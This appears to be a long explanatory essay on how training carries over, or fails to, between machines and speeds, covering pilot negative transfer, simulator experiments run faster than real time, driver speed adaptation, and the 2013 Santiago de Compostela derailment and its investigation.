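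The US Army Research Institute told Army aviation planners that scientific evidence does not support the common belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to be effective. Carretta and Dunlap's 1998 review of military studies, which Neal and colleagues summarise, also suggests that pilots can benefit from simulators that are far from realistic. Leaving out features of the aircraft is less dangerous than teaching a response that causes problems in the real aircraft.

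### When old habits make performance worse

Negative transfer typically begins when a familiar cue needs a different response. A pilot who sinks a little too low while landing a propeller aircraft can wait a moment, add some power, and recover almost at once. After a few thousand landings, the pilot does this without thinking. In an early jet, the view through the windscreen is the same, but the engine takes several seconds to respond, so the pilot has to add power much sooner.

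The pilot knows the engine is slow and could explain this in a classroom. But remembering it during a landing takes effort, and the old habit is quicker, so the pilot waits as usual and may remember the slow engine too late. *Above Real-Time Training Applied to Air Combat Skills* (Crane, Guckenberger and colleagues, 1997), a study of simulators that run faster than real time, distinguishes automatic processing, which is fast, nearly effortless and not under direct control, from controlled processing, which is slow and laborious and which people need for anything new.

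Old habits cause more trouble when people have less time to respond. If the old response takes half a second and the correct one takes two seconds, a person with five seconds can start wrongly and recover, but a person with one second will probably act on the old habit.

Moving between similar machines can therefore be risky. A sailor learning to fly has few habits that a cockpit could trigger, whereas a pilot moving between two nearly identical cockpits has many. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found that much of the earlier research shares this idea, holding that people are most likely to apply an old method wrongly when the new task looks like the old one but works differently. This is a concern for the short differences training that pilots get on a new variant. Most of their skill carries over,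 but the small part that doesn't may matter a lot, so EASA's insistence on practice seems sensible.

Experiments on negative transfer are rare. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies, most of them laboratory studies that bore little resemblance to airline training. They quote psychologists who noted in 1989 that there were many anecdotes about negative transfer but few convincing experiments. One possible reason is that negative transfer is itself rare. Another is that it occurs mainly in sudden emergencies, which are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

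Pennings and colleagues, based partly at Delft University of Technology, interviewed ten training experts with long experience as instructors. Seven came from commercial aviation and one each from military aviation, shipping and medicine. The experts gave several examples of people learning the wrong thing from training.

- **Aborted take-offs.** Pilots practise again and again for an engine failure before V1, the speed above which they must continue the take-off. They learn to abort within a second. One expert said that 90% of pilots who had a burst tyre also aborted, though a burst tyre halves the braking capacity, so that the aircraft could not stop on the runway.
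- **Hard landings.** Another expert had learned in a Boeing 737 simulator to soften a late landing by keeping the engine power on. He found out later that if the real aircraft bounces with the power on, the spoilers retract and it starts flying again.
- **A medical emergency.** Trainees practised preparing a drug with a simple salt solution, which one person could do in time. The real drug came in about 15 ampoules and needed several people, as staff discovered during an emergency.

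In the tyre example, the training succeeded in teaching pilots a fast response to one cue, but they then gave the same response to a similar cue. Several experts thought that repeating a few standard emergencies produces people who reach for a procedure before they have understood the problem, and recommended practising a greater variety of situations. But they also said that people under stress fall back on old habits, so basic skills must be automatic. These recommendations are in tension, and the research offers little help in balancing them. One experiment that Pennings and colleagues cite found negative transfer both when practice varied too little and when it varied too much.

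The experts disagreed about whether to let trainees ignore a stall warning to practise recovering from a full stall. Two thought that pilots could easily tell an exercise from reality, while three worried that the exercise would teach them to ignore real warnings. None of them could point to data. All ten agreed that organisations rarely measure the effects of their training, partly because regulators require much of it.

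These interviews are useful for ideas about what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. The researchers chose the experts from their own professional network, explained negative transfer to them, and then asked for examples. The 90% figure is one expert's recollection.

### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 hit the turbulent wake of another aircraft shortly after taking off from New York. The pilot flying pushed the rudder hard from side to side several times. The forces tore off the tail fin, and the aircraft crashed.

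The NTSB listed two contributing factors, the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. The program taught pilots to recover from upsets, which are unintended and extreme attitudes such as a steep roll. According to the passages from the accident report that Pennings and colleagues quote, the course included an unrealistic simulator exercise in which wake turbulence caused an upset and the simulator temporarily reduced the effect of the pilot's controls. The investigators thought that the exercise could have harmed the first officer's flying in several ways.

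He could have learned to associate wake turbulence with a need for aggressive recovery, although wake encounters are usually brief. Because the simulator inhibited the controls, he could have learned to make large movements that worked there but were inappropriate or dangerous in the air. The real aircraft would then have responded quite differently, which might have surprised and confused him.

This is a plausible account of negative transfer. A quasi-transfer test would not have caught the problem, since the technique worked in the simulator. But the evidence is indirect. The investigators wrote that the exercise "could have" had these effects, because nobody can observe which habit produced a particular pedal movement. Many other pilots took the course without breaking an aircraft. The design of the rudder system also mattered, because a response learned in training is dangerous only if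 the aircraft allows the pilot to make it.

### Moving to automated cockpits

Flight 587 involved one wrong response, but pilots who move to a highly automated aircraft have to change how they work throughout the flight. These airliners have electronic, or "glass", cockpits, and a flight management system can steer them for most of the journey along a route the pilots type in. Between 1996 and 1998, the European Commission funded a study of the change in pilots' work, called ECOTTRIS, whose partners included British Airways and research institutes in the Netherlands and Britain.

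In the project's final report, *European Collaboration On Transition Training Research for Improved Safety*, Roessingh, van Gent and colleagues (1998) ranked seven groups of skills by their importance for coping with difficult situations and by the share of pilots who wanted more training in them. Crew resource management is the way crew members communicate, divide the work and check one another.

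| Skill | Importance | Need for more training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the automation | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| Decision making | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| Crew resource management | 2 | 3 |
| Manual flying | 3 (tied) | 4 |
| Choosing the right standard procedure | 3 (tied) | 5 |
| Knowing the standard procedures | 3 (tied) | 7 |
| Standard cockpit handling | 4 | 6 |

Pilots felt least prepared to understand the automation and decide what to do, which are the skills of a supervisor. They were more comfortable with the procedures, which courses can easily teach and test. These opinions have limits, since people may not notice gaps in their own knowledge. Several pilots who rated their understanding of the flight management system as high still admitted having trouble with it.

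Roessingh and colleagues also conducted 58 interviews at European airlines. Pilots often flew their old aircraft until a few days before the course started, so they had little time to prepare. The courses spent very little time on the differences and similarities between the old and new aircraft, where one would expect negative transfer. Pilots reported that surprises from the automation and errors caused by old habits tended to occur soon after training. Airlines were shortening the courses while pilots were asking for more training.

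Manufacturers automated the same functions in different ways, sometimes even across their own models, so a habit that was right for one autopilot could be wrong for the next. The researchers expected many pilots to move from one manufacturer's aircraft to another's. Airlines also had their own rules, and 34% of pilots said their airline prohibited some autopilot modes.

The project's review of accident and incident reports is harder to use because the researchers selected reports by searching for words connected with human factors, training and automation. Its percentages therefore don't apply to accidents in general. Poor crew resource management appeared in 39% of the selected reports, improper use of systems in 15%, complacency in 13% and confusion about the automation's current mode in 6%. Roessingh and colleagues also note that glass cockpits had a better safety record than older aircraft.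 Pilots may well have made more mistakes just after converting but later been safer than they would have been in their old cockpits.

Systems in glass cockpits also failed about a tenth as often as those in older aircraft. This is good for passengers, but it gives crews less practice in handling failures, which can be harder to understand because the systems are so closely connected. When a failure occurs, the crew must switch from planning the flight ahead to controlling the aircraft from moment to moment.

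The researchers tried out two inexpensive remedies: a booklet of training scenarios on crew communication, priorities and automation, and a personal-computer simulation of the Boeing 747-400 that let pilots explore how its automated systems interact. Airline staff liked both, and the simulation gave pilots the place they had wanted to experiment without using up expensive simulator time. Favourable opinions don't establish that either remedy reduces errors. Testing whether the simulation does would require giving it to some trainees and not others, and comparing their mistakes during the first months in the new aircraft.

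### From fast to slow

Moving to a slower machine also causes trouble. A pilot writing for the Flight Safety Foundation described his first take-off attempt in a C-47, a bulky propeller transport, after long experience in the T-38 jet trainer. He swerved back and forth across the runway until his instructor took control. This is ordinary negative transfer, because the C-47 responded slowly and needed a different combination of brakes and power.

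Drivers who leave a motorway are still in the same car and know how to drive it slowly, but after a long time at high speed, a lower speed feels slower than it is. This effect is called speed adaptation. Schmidt and Tiffin (1969), in *Distortion of drivers' estimates of automobile speed*, asked ten male students to judge when they were driving at 40 mph after varying periods at 70 mph. The students judged a speed above 40 mph to be 40.

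The effect probably isn't limited to driving. In the experiments in *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, people who watched 30 seconds of fast-forward video of walkers and runners then judged normal speed to be too slow.

In a 1978 test on real roads, Matthews found that drivers who had adapted to freeway speeds travelled 7% faster on the same kind of city street than drivers who had not, according to Crane and colleagues' summary. On a street where others drive at 50 km/h, that is 53.5 km/h, with about 14% more crash energy. Casey and Lund found in 1987 that the effect remained even when drivers had to stop before entering the street. Because a stop removes all of the car's speed, the difference must lie in the driver and not in a car that is still slowing down.

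People who have just left a freeway may drive faster than local traffic for reasons other than perception, such as being on a longer journey, being in more of a hurry or liking to drive fast. Field studies that compare them with local traffic can't rule this out, even when repeated with the same comparison. Casey and Lund (1992), in *Changes in speed and speed adaptation*, replicated their earlier result. Ferguson (1996), in *Traffic behaviour on the road network connected to an urban motorway*, found the same pattern at three places in Glasgow where motorway traffic joined the streets at traffic lights, though he called the analysis preliminary.

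In *Driving behavior at transitions from motorways to secondary roads*, Ariën, Brijs and colleagues (2012) had the same 111 people drive a secondary road in a simulator twice, once after a town with a 50 km/h limit and once after a motorway with a 120 km/h limit. Over the following 5 km, they drove on average only 1.1 km/h (1.5%) faster after the motorway. Earlier studies had found increases of 3% to 7%. Part of the larger effect in the field may therefore come from differences between drivers. But the simulator did not move, and the drivers had to leave the motorway by ramps and junctions that forced many of them to slow down first, which may also explain the smaller effect.

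Curved exit ramps slowed drivers to about 60 km/h, while straight ones left them at about 80. Junction design affected speed only for the first 100 metres, and neither ramp nor junction design made a significant difference to average speed over the whole 5 km. This suggests that road design can slow drivers at a particular point but has little influence on the speed they choose later. Even a small average effect could matter where limits drop sharply. Hussain, Alhajyaseen and colleagues (2021), in *Optical pavement treatments and their impact on speed and lateral position*, note that crash rates are usually higher there, though drivers may also face junctions, pedestrians and other new hazards in these places.

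There appears to be no published experiment on whether train drivers misjudge their speed after leaving a high-speed line. *Proposals for the continued study of driver performance* (Fletcher and Colbeck, 1972), a British Rail document, raised the possibility that drivers of fast trains would have difficulty with speed restrictions and restrictive signals.

Later British work has concentrated on signalling. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, interviewed drivers who switch between signalling systems. According to UIC's *United Kingdom* (2017), a news item from the international railway association, the drivers felt that training had prepared them well, despite some problems at first. RSSB warned that more frequent switches, or switches in complicated places, could leave drivers unsure which system was protecting the train. This is dangerous because a driver who wrongly believes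 that the equipment will brake the train has less reason to brake it.

If the results for cars also held for trains, a driver aiming for 80 km/h by feel would travel at about 81 to 86 km/h. That error is much too small to explain a derailment like the one near Santiago de Compostela, where the driver had come off a high-speed line onto a slower approach. Train drivers also have a speedometer and, unlike most motorists, must know the limits of their route by heart. Speed adaptation might still make a driver slower to feel that something is wrong after missing a braking point, but nobody seems to have tested this.

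## Simulators that run faster than real time

In above-real-time training, a simulator plays events faster than they happen in reality. The hope is that someone who has practised at one and a half times normal speed will have time to spare in the real task. The idea came from NASA's work with rocket aircraft. Pilots of the X-15 spent more than ten hours in a simulator for every ten minutes of flight, and still said things like "It sure seems to happen faster in the real airplane". Jack Kolf, a NASA project manager, wrote in a 1973 memo, reprinted by Crane and colleagues, that pilots had complained of this for at least ten years. The complaint was strongest in a pilot's first few flights in an aircraft and faded with experience, but never went away.

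Kolf sped up the simulator of the M2-F3, a wingless rocket aircraft, by a factor of 1.5, so that a 10-minute mission took 6 minutes 40 seconds. Three pilots who had flown the aircraft tried it, and within half a minute they remarked how much it felt like the real flight. This is weak evidence, because the pilots compared the simulator with flights they remembered from months before, and Kolf admitted that such comments aren't very reliable. The M2-F3 programme also ended before any pilot could train this way and then fly.

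Other engineers doubted that the clock had much to do with it, since a pilot in a real rocket aircraft also feels strong acceleration and wears a pressure suit. Results from a later NASA project partly counter this objection. Its pilots sat in a cockpit on the ground and flew a small unmanned glider, a scale model of the F-15 fighter, by radio. They were in no danger and felt no acceleration, yet they too said that a simulator at 1.4 times real time felt like the actual flight. Their hearts beat about as fast as when they flew test aircraft in person, while their heart rates stayed low in simulator runs. Robert Hoey, a NASA test engineer, argued in 1976 that a pilot who knows the flight's success depends on him becomes anxious, and that the anxiety makes him feel mentally behind and rushed, even though his trained hands still do the right things on time. This is plausible, but the heart-rate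 data measure stress and not the pilots' sense of time.

The pilots of the unmanned glider did about 70% of their training runs in real time. They did the last 30%, in the final day or so before a flight, at 1.4 times that speed. Four of them told Hoey that the faster runs left them less rushed and more confident, though no more relaxed. Hoey acknowledged that the pilots had little to compare this with, because nearly all the flights had followed accelerated training.

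### Changing the clock

A simulator recalculates the position of everything many times a second. Each calculation assumes that a fixed slice of time has passed since the last one, so the speed of the simulated world is

simulated seconds per real second = calculations per second × time slice

A simulator runs in real time if it makes 60 calculations a second and each one advances the simulation by 1/60 of a second. Engineers can speed it up to 1.5 simulated seconds per real second by making 90 calculations a second, if the computer is fast enough, or by keeping 60 and advancing the simulation by 1/40 of a second each time. To check the result, a pilot flies straight for a minute, then repeats the flight with the simulator running at double speed, and should reach the same place in 30 seconds.

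The change takes little time. Kolf's team could switch speeds in under fifteen minutes, and for a 1994 demonstration engineers converted each of several networked simulators in under an hour. The main technical risk is that old software stores the time slice in several places. If the flight model speeds up and the landing gear model does not, the simulation malfunctions when the pilot tries to land.

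Asking the pilot to fly faster would not have the same effect as speeding up the simulator's clock, because the enemy aircraft, the missiles and the sweep of the radar would keep their old pace, and the pilot's own aircraft would handle differently. But a faster clock distorts the handling too. An aircraft banked at 30° and flying at 300 knots turns through about 126° a minute. At double speed, the ground passes as if the aircraft were doing 600 knots, and the aircraft turns through 252° a minute. A real aircraft at 600 knots and the same bank would turn through only 63°. The pilot's arm doesn't speed up, so a half-second reach for a switch takes three-quarters of a simulated second at 1.5 times real time. NASA's pilots noticed this but thought it a minor problem.

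The distortion matters for conversion training, where trainers might speed up the simulator of the old vehicle to prepare people for a faster one. This lets people rehearse a faster pace of work, but not the handling of a faster machine. For example, the train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 2.6 km to slow from 200 to 80 km/h. At 1.5 times real time, it appears to slow from 300 to 120 km/h in the same 2.6 km, but a real train with the same brakes would need about 5.8 km. A driver who learned braking points this way would start braking more than 3 km too late.

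### Early experiments

Vidulich, Yeh and Schneider (1983), whose work Crane and colleagues summarise, taught university students to direct aircraft through a turn on a radar screen. At 260 knots the turn takes about five minutes, which is so slow that a beginner can hardly see it happening. One group trained mostly at 20 times real time, where the turn took 15 seconds. In four hours, this group practised about 260 fast turns and three or four at normal speed, while the group training in real time practised about 32. In a two-hour test at normal speed, the accelerated group was significantly better at starting turns properly.

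The best-known success involved tank gunnery. *Teaching high-performance skills using above-real-time training* describes 25 men with no experience who practised on a simulator at normal speed, 1.6 times normal speed, twice normal speed, a planned sequence of speeds or a random mix of speeds. In a test at normal speed, all four accelerated groups beat the real-time group. The random-mix group did best, scoring about 50% higher than the real-time group after 25% less training time.

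With 25 people in five conditions, each group had only about five, and picking out the best of the four accelerated groups exaggerates the benefit. If speed made no difference, the real-time group would still come last one time in five. The size of the gap makes luck a less likely explanation, but groups of five are too small to estimate the gap reliably.

Guckenberger and colleagues then tried a less familiar task. Students wore a virtual-reality headset and a glove, and had to touch moving cubes with an image of their own hand. One group trained at 1.7 times the standard speed, and everyone took the test at the standard speed. The accelerated group did no better, but they rated the test as less work, which would be some benefit if it lasted. Crane and colleagues suggest that the tank task was easier to speed up because anyone who has played video games already knows how to put cross-hairs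 on a target and shoot.

The results for trained pilots were also mixed. In *The effects of Above Real-Time Training (ARTT) in an F-16 simulator*, Stanney, Lane and Guckenberger (1994) had 24 F-16 pilots practise three tasks at normal speed, 1.5 times normal speed, twice normal speed or a random mix of speeds, then tested them all at normal speed.

- **Emergency procedure with an enemy aircraft approaching.** The accelerated pilots were 28% more accurate and shot down six times as many enemy aircraft as the real-time group.
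- **Getting behind another aircraft.** The groups did not differ statistically.
- **One against two in air combat.** Pilots who had trained at mixed speeds locked on to their targets and shot them down faster than the other groups.

With about six pilots in each group, a sixfold difference in aircraft shot down may depend on a few fights. The low-cost simulator also could not reproduce a realistic emergency. *Teaching high-performance skills*, which also covers this experiment, reports that most measures in the other two tasks favoured the accelerated groups. Three years later, Crane, Guckenberger and colleagues called those results inconclusive because the fights had been hard to score. The later judgement deserves more weight because Guckenberger had little reason to play down a success: he worked for a company that made simulators, and the 1994 paper describes efforts to commercialise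 the method.

### The Air Force experiments of 1997

Crane and colleagues wanted better simulators and trainees who would do the job. Their three experiments each compared real time with 1.5 times real time and ended with a test in real time.

The first experiment used 14 F-16 pilots with an average of 939 hours in the aircraft. In the radar task, they flew straight towards a group of enemy aircraft and used the radar to work out how many there were, what they were doing and which was the greatest threat. In the intercept task, they also had to manoeuvre in behind one of them. An evaluator scored each pilot during the run and again afterwards, when the pilot described what had happened. The third experiment gave the radar task to 24 student pilots.

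| Test in real time | Real-time group | Accelerated group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pilots, radar, during the run | 79% | 78% | No |
| Experienced pilots, radar, description afterwards | 80% | 82% | No |
| Experienced pilots, intercept, during the run | 74% | 73% | No |
| Experienced pilots, intercept, description afterwards | 71% | 85% | No |
| Students, radar, during the run | 77.5% | 81.7% | No (p = 0.062) |
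| Students, radar, description afterwards | 75.8% | 82.5% | Yes (p = 0.026) |

The results for experienced pilots don't quite support Crane and colleagues' conclusion that accelerated training was more efficient. The accelerated group did as well with two-thirds of the simulator time, but a 14-point gap in the intercept task was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. It also included no pilots who skipped the training. The real-time group's scores during the radar runs barely changed from the easy scenarios to the test, so these pilots may have learned little from the session. If so, they would have done just as well with a third less training, even at normal speed.

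The experiment also did not confirm NASA pilots' reports of feeling less pressed for time at normal speed after accelerated practice. On the normal-speed test, pilots who had practiced at accelerated speed gave workload ratings that did not differ from those of the real-time group.

In the second experiment, 12 of the same pilots dealt with emergencies. They all first practised in real time until they could complete the task, which usually took three or four attempts. They then did six more runs, either in real time or accelerated, followed by four test runs in real time. The two groups did equally well when they faced only an engine failure followed by one enemy aircraft. The harder version had an overheating light, an engine failure, a hydraulic warning and two enemy aircraft in succession. In that version, the pilots who had trained in accelerated time restarted the engine, responded to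 the hydraulic warning and shot down both aircraft significantly faster than the others, but their response to the overheating light was not significantly different.

This is the best evidence that accelerated practice does more than save time, because both groups had the same number of runs. But it is only one experiment with 12 people, all of whom had taken part in the previous one, and its statistical tests are calculated for 13.

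It also measured how fast the pilots were, but a faster response isn't always better in an emergency. Hoey wrote that when someone suggested accelerated simulators to a training expert at a major airline, the expert replied that his crews already reacted too fast and did the wrong thing. Pilots make this kind of mistake when they abort a take-off for a burst tyre because they have practised aborting for engine failures. Hoey answered that a pilot who learns the right actions in real time, and then practises them in accelerated time, will find the rush of a real emergency familiar and make fewer mistakes. The pilots in the 1997 experiment learned the actions first, but they knew which emergencies were coming. A test of Hoey's answer would have to include a problem that looked like one they had practised but needed a different response.

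The students in the third experiment had between 40 and 130 hours in the F-16. The real-time group did 10 practice scenarios in an average of 26.5 minutes of simulator time, and the accelerated group did 15 in 30.2 minutes. The accelerated students scored lower during the first five runs, 74% against 79%, but ended up ahead. Of the six accelerated students whom the researchers asked, only two said that their training had run faster than real time.

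The students' gain is modest, and the evaluator may have added to it. He ran both the training and the test, so he would have known whether a student had done 10 scenarios or 15. The accelerated group also spent longer discussing the scenarios with him, so their whole session lasted 60 minutes, compared with 47 for the other group.

Trainees who practise on accelerated simulators score lower during practice, so a school that requires a minimum simulator score before a student may fly would hold them back. Crane and colleagues recommend setting a different standard for these trainees or giving them more runs.

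### More practice or practice under pressure

Speeding up a simulator could help because people get more practice in an hour. It could also help because practising under time pressure teaches them to do the task with less thought. Whether an experiment can tell these explanations apart depends on what the researchers hold equal.

| Held equal | What the accelerated group gets | Experiments | If the accelerated group does better |
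|---|---|---|---|
| Number of practice runs | Less time in the simulator | Tank gunnery; experienced F-16 pilots | Extra practice can't be the reason |
| Time in the simulator | More practice runs | Air traffic control; student F-16 pilots | Either explanation could be right |

The result for students is therefore weak evidence about time pressure. To separate the effect of speed from that of the number of scenarios, researchers would need four groups, doing either 10 or 15 scenarios at either normal or accelerated speed. If students who did 15 scenarios performed equally well at both speeds, the faster pace saved them about 15 minutes but did not add to what they learned.

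Instructors can also save training time without speeding up the simulator. *The Effect of Task Fidelity on Learning Curves* (Ritter and McDermott, 2020) discusses a simplified simulation for teaching electronic maintenance that removes delays and many of the actions. It initially takes about a quarter as long as the realistic version, so trainees get about four times as many attempts in the same time. In a flight simulator, an instructor can save time by starting each run just before the difficult part.

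Even when the number of runs is equal, time pressure is not the only possible explanation for the benefit. Varied practice may also contribute. The random mix of speeds worked best in the tank experiment, and Stanney and colleagues connect their findings with older research in which varied practice of any kind helped. The benefit may also come from a temporary contrast. Someone who has just spent an hour in a fast simulator may find normal speed easy for a while, just as drivers who leave a motorway find city speeds slow. In the 1997 experiments, the tests came straight after the training, so a temporary effect would have looked like learning. Crane and colleagues recommended research into how long the benefit lasts, which an airline or air force would need to know.

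All of these experiments are quasi-transfer studies, meaning they tested people in simulators rather than real aircraft. The original claim that accelerated practice makes real flight feel slower still rests on the comments of NASA's pilots. *Above-Real-Time Training (ARTT) Improves Transfer to a Simulated Flight Control Task* (Donderi, Niall and colleagues, 2012) reported another positive result, also in a simulated task.

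### Learning the procedure first

Kolf thought that only the last hour or two of training should be accelerated. Crane and colleagues explain why, using a model by the psychologists Fitts and Posner that divides learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, trainees follow instructions slowly and make many mistakes. In the associative stage, they turn the instructions into practised routines, and in the autonomous stage they perform quickly and almost without thinking. Beginners hold each step in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. If events come too fast for them to work through the steps, they can't learn from one event before the next arrives. People who already know the steps can use the extra pressure to make those steps automatic.

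In *Effect of Above Real Time Training and Post Flight Feedback* (Khan, Rossi and colleagues, 2003), students with little or no flying experience practiced level turns on a desktop simulator. The accelerated groups flew five turns at 1.5 times real time and then five at 2 times, while the others flew ten in real time. Half of each group got comments from an instructor after every flight. On a harder turn at normal speed, students who had trained in real time did significantly better than those who had trained faster, and students who had received feedback did significantly better than those who had not. The students who trained fast without feedback did worst. They did not improve during training, and they got worse when the speed rose to 2 times.

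Khan and colleagues then added two groups who started at 2 times real time and slowed to 1.5 times. With 30 students in the analysis, the differences between groups were no longer significant, though the fast group without feedback was still well behind. With five students per group, the study could detect only large differences, so this result doesn't show that speed is harmless. Khan and colleagues concluded that accelerated training had no advantage for this manoeuvre and that real-time practice with feedback was the most efficient.

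Other studies of beginners offer little evidence that accelerated training helps. *Effects of Above Real Time Training (ARTT) On Individual Skills* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2001) cites an experiment in which students who finished their training with accelerated flights did about as well as students who trained entirely in real time. In Ali and colleagues' own study, six teams, each with a student pilot and a student navigator, alternated between normal speed and 1.5 times normal speed. They concluded that the accelerated flights had helped, but every team followed the same sequence and none trained only in real time, so the teams may have improved through practice alone.

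The rule about learning the procedure first has exceptions. The air traffic control students and the tank gunners were beginners, and both groups did better after accelerated training. Crane and colleagues reply that the controllers practised so much that they soon left the cognitive stage, and that the gunnery task was familiar from video games. These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results were known, and almost any result could be explained by choosing which tasks count as familiar. A student project on gunnery, which Khan and colleagues cite, supports the rule more directly. It found that accelerated practice after real-time training worked better than either alone.

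The benefit of accelerated practice also seems to depend on the task. In the 1997 intercepts, the evaluator noticed that pilots' scores depended mainly on choosing a good angle of approach, not on working the radar quickly. Accelerated practice had no effect on that choice. Crane and colleagues suggest that case studies, reviewing video, or stopping the simulator and trying again would teach such decisions better. Ali and colleagues cite 1994 research in which accelerated training had inconsistent or even harmful effects on complex decisions. This fits the theory, since a person can make a fixed sequence of actions automatic, but a decision with several good options needs thought.

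### Events too fast or too slow to follow

Most of these experiments used speeds between 1.4 and 2 times real time, so a task that normally allows ten seconds has to be done in about five to seven. The training can work because people are able to do the task in that time, although at first it takes effort and they make mistakes. Practice makes the response more habitual.

Simulators that run faster than real time can't train people to keep up with software that acts in milliseconds, because a person needs about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal they are expecting. Trainees would only practice responding too late, whether the simulator ran at 1.5 or 20 times real time.

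Speeding up a simulator can also make slow events easier to follow. Of these experiments, only the air traffic control one sped up time for this purpose, and it ran by far the fastest, showing five minutes in 15 seconds so that an aircraft's path through a turn became obvious. Supervisors might learn this way to recognise gradual drift, such as a ship edging off course while its autopilot appears to be working. Accelerated replay would help less with the record of an AI agent's hour-long task, because the record is mostly text and people read it at their own speed. None of these experiments tried accelerated replay on people learning to supervise automation.

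## Two train derailments and how their causes were assigned

An accident investigator has only one event to study, unlike an experimenter, and must judge what would have happened if something had been different. Investigators and courts can reach very different conclusions about similar accidents.

In Spain in 2013 and in the United States in 2017, a passenger train entered a sharp curve at more than twice the speed limit. Both lines had opened recently, and neither train had working equipment that would slow it for the curve. The Spanish driver received a prison sentence. In the American case, federal investigators blamed no individual and traced the derailment mainly to the organisations that had opened the line and to the engineer's training. (American railways call a train driver an engineer.)

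### The derailment near Santiago de Compostela

The railway from Ourense to Santiago de Compostela, in north-western Spain, opened in December 2011 as part of a future high-speed line from Madrid. Most of the new railway allowed speeds of up to 300 km/h. After 84 km it met the old railway in a curve with a radius of 402 metres and a speed limit of 80 km/h. On 24 July 2013, a train from Madrid derailed there, killing 80 people.

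Articles about the accident often put the train's speed in the curve at 190 or 200 km/h. The figures here come from the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's official report, *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013*.

The line had two safety systems: ERTMS, the European form of automatic train protection, and ASFA, an older Spanish system that mainly responds to signals. ASFA gets its information from balises, which are transponders on the track. The engineering rules called for balises at signals, level crossings and temporary speed limits, but not at permanent speed limits.

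For trains heading to Santiago, ERTMS ended 4.2 km before the curve, and this train wasn't using it. The on-board equipment had proved unreliable in trains of its class, so the operator, Renfe, asked to run them on this line with ASFA alone. Adif, the state company that manages the tracks, agreed. ASFA held the train to about 200 km/h and warned the driver twice that evening when he went slightly over, but it had no information about the curve.

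| Time | Distance to the curve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:39:15 | 5.9 km | The driver answers a phone call at 199 km/h |
| 20:39:52 | 3.9 km | A sound in the cab marks the approach to the signal where he normally began to brake |
| 20:40:55 | 0.4 km | He speaks his last words on the phone |
| 20:40:59 | 0.2 km | He applies the emergency brake at 195 km/h |
| 20:41:06 | 185 m into the curve | The train derails at 179 km/h |

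The caller was the train manager, who looked after the passengers. He asked whether the train would fit on the track beside the station building at Puentedeume, a later stop, so that passengers would not have to cross the rails. The driver told him three times that it would. Based on the braking figures used earlier, the last safe moment to start slowing down came about 40 seconds before the call ended.

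During the call, the train passed three boards, the signal, and another board in a tunnel that required drivers to change ASFA's mode. He did not change it. A sign showing the limit of 80 stood 45 metres past the start of the curve. All this time, he kept pressing the pedal that proves a driver is conscious, which can detect a driver who has collapsed but not one who has lost track of where he is. He usually pressed it before the alarm reminded him, and he told the public prosecutor that drivers do this without noticing.

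He said he had thought the curve was still some way off and his speed was safe. Speed adaptation may have contributed to that feeling, but the phone call is enough to explain the mistake.

### What the driver knew about the curve

The driver joined Renfe in 1982 and became a driver in 2003. He drove freight trains until 2008 and Madrid commuter trains until 2011, then moved to faster, long-distance trains in Galicia about two years before the accident. He was well past his first runs by then, having driven the Ourense–Santiago line 59 times, counting both directions, 18 of them in this class of train. He began driving both the line and the train shortly before he was formally authorised for them, perhaps because he was still under instruction.

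In five years his supervisors had examined his train's speed records 43 times, most recently three days before the accident, and had ridden with him 16 times. One of those rides was on this line on 1 July, just over three weeks before the derailment.

The driver knew the limit and usually started braking at the same place, so another course on the route would probably have taught him little. When asked whether ASFA had played a part, he told the prosecutor that "it all depends on me having to know" where to slow down.

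A lead driver at Renfe had noticed this dependence on memory. On 26 December 2011, about two weeks after the line opened, he e-mailed his manager and several colleagues about two problems. The handover from ERTMS to ASFA could trigger unwanted emergency braking, and the speed limit dropped suddenly to 80 km/h with no advance sign and no ERTMS cover. He suggested asking for permanent signs.

Adif dealt with the unwanted braking within weeks by imposing a temporary speed limit. Nobody discussed the curve at any meeting, although at least nine people at Renfe were in a position to know about the warning, and there is no record that the warning reached Adif. A handover fault stops trains and makes them late, so people have a reason to fix it, whereas the curve had not yet caused any trouble.

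The lead driver and his manager reasoned that the change of speed complied with the regulations, so in place of a technical safeguard they decided to give drivers more training and to warn them about the line during supervised runs. The lead driver's colleagues gave this advice to drivers of medium-distance trains, but the train that crashed was a long-distance service. Even if its driver had received the advice, it would have told him what he already knew.

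### The official report and its critics

The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission concluded that the cause was excessive speed, and that the driver did not follow the timetable and the table of maximum speeds. The only contributory cause it listed was that the phone call had reduced his attention.

This conclusion is accurate about the last two minutes, but it doesn't explain why a two-minute lapse was enough to derail the train. The commission's recommendations come much closer to explaining this. It asked Adif to mark large speed reductions with signs and to install balises that would make trains brake before them. It asked Renfe to improve how it handles reports of hazards, and the national safety authority to require a risk assessment of new lines, including the places where they join older ones. None of the recommendations called for more driver training.

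The commission's records suggest why signs and training would not have been enough. It had investigated six earlier derailments caused mainly by excessive speed, all on curves that had the required signs but no ASFA balises. In 2008, a passenger train at Medina del Campo had taken a 90 km/h curve at 151 km/h. Five of the derailments were on a smaller network, Feve, and the commission had mostly responded by asking Feve to do more about drivers' risky behaviour. Five derailments in four years are too few to show whether that advice worked, but it did not end the problem.

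Renfe had warned drivers in a July 2011 leaflet that a person on the phone soon treats driving as the less important task, but the leaflet was only advice. The driver said he had to answer the train manager's call because there might be a fire on board. The train manager said he called then because he would be busy with passengers once the train stopped.

Critics also questioned whether the inquiry was independent. The commission belonged to the Ministry of Development, which had approved the route of the line. The investigating team included the safety directors of Adif and Renfe, each of whom submitted a personal report. Ineco, a state-owned engineering company, provided technical support. According to Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, an article on a railway news site, Ineco's engineers had advised before the line opened against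 running this class of train without ERTMS. In 2016 the EU's rail agency criticised the inquiry for lacking independence and failing to examine the underlying causes.

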